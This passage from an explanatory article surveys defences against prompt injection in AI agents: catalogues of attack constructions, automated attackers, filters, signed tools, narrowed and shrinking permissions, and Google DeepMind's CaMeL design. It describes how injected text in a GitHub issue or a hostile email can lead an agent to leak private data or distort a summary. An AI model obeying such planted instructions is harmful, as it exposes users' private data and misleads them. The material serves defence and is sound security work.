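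The three accounts explain attacks that mislead a model, but none covers everything in the protocol lists. So a team also needs the usual measures for protecting tokens, connections and servers.

### Choosing a defence

A catalogue of constructions is most useful for training and testing models. Damianakis and Psounis have begun using PIAtlas to guide an automated attacker that revises AgentDojo's injections against GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 27B. They report that the success rate per attempt was within the range OpenAI gives for its attacker, GPT-Red, but they haven't yet published the figures. They plan to label each successful attack by class, train models on the results, and then test the models against each class again. This could show whether training against fake system messages also helps against other classes, such as invented emergencies.

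The same catalogue is a less reliable guide to filtering, because an attacker can easily change the construction. If a filter removes fake system messages, the attacker can make the same request in plain prose. Some disclosed incidents used only a bare command, which leaves a filter with no disguise to detect.

A catalogue organised by protocol layer helps a team decide who should implement each defence. Shen and colleagues make the host application responsible for isolating untrusted content, while Maloyan and Namiot propose signing tool definitions so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

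The GitHub MCP case shows how much the choice of defence matters. The table gives the likely effect of several defences on this attack, although nobody appears to have tested them all against it.

| Defence | Likely effect on the GitHub MCP case |
|---|---|
| A filter for fake system messages | Works only if the attacker uses one |
| Signed tool definitions | None, because the server was genuine |
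| User approval for access to another project | Works if the user reads the request and refuses it |
| Tracking private data and blocking its publication | Works if the tracking survives rewording by the model |
| Access to only one project per session | Stops the leak if the session covers only the public project |

The last defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the agent can't open the private projects, nothing in the issue can make it publish them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of permissions in systems with several agents, distinguishes this defence, authorisation outside the model, from two others. Masking content keeps the injected text away from the model, controlling information flow limits where its influence can spread, and authorisation limits the damage once the agent is already following the attacker. The study treats the three as complementary.

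Permissions need to be specific to have this effect. Maloyan and Namiot found that skills for Claude Code specify which types of tool an agent may use but not what it may use them on. A skill with permission to read files can read any file, including those that contain passwords. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, access to outside services has a similar problem, and a system called AC4A is meant to replace all-or-nothing access with finer limits.

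Tool calls are harder to check when one agent delegates work to another, because the system has to know on whose authority the second agent is acting as well as whether it may make the call. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes permissions that can only shrink as they pass from agent to agent. If $P_1$ is the set of actions open to the first agent and $P_2$ the set it passes on, then $P_2 \subseteq P_1$, so an injection that spreads from the first agent to the second doesn't give the attacker any new actions.

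Shi and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixed permissions and offer a proof that such permissions fail. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes important files only if the program stops. A checker that could always determine whether such an agent was safe could also determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this, so no perfect checker exists.

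The proof is sound, but it only concerns predicting what an agent will try to do. A system can block file deletion without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. The main weakness of fixed permissions is that many tasks require risky ones. An email assistant that writes replies has to be able to send email, and a rule that allows replies will also allow some harmful ones.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that researchers have neglected the permission stage in favour of the two earlier stages. Their table of defences lists none for permissions, which they describe as a matter for policy, so the gap partly reflects how they classified the work. They variously give the size of their collection as over 200, 87 and 81 papers. By September 2026, *Delegation Without Trust* could cite a growing body of work on moving permission decisions out of the model.

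### Whether anyone can remove the problem

The sources of the view that developers can contain prompt injection but can't solve it include two December 2025 posts that Damianakis and Psounis cite. One is OpenAI's post about ChatGPT Atlas, and the other is "Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)" from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Results for trained defences support this view. Maloyan and Namiot report that the SecAlign training method cut the attack success rate from 96% to 2%, but Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained with SecAlign's successor, did much worse against attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition.

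CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that a model will sometimes be fooled. It uses two models. The first writes a plan for the user's request as a short program without seeing any untrusted content, so hostile text can't add a step to the plan. The second reads the untrusted content but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before passing any data to a tool.

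Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security. The other 23% are tasks it did not complete under that guarantee, not successful attacks. The figure is specific to AgentDojo, and a fixed plan is less suitable for tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

Even when the plan works, the strongest designs of this kind protect only the sequence of actions and the movement of data, as Damianakis and Psounis point out. The model that reads the content can still confuse instructions with data. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore compatible with the position of OpenAI and the NCSC, because it prevents some consequences of this confusion but not the confusion itself.

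If the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, CaMeL's plan would be to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. The hostile email can't make the assistant send the meeting notes to a stranger, because the plan has no step for sending anything. But it could still make the summary leave out an important message or give the wrong time for a meeting.
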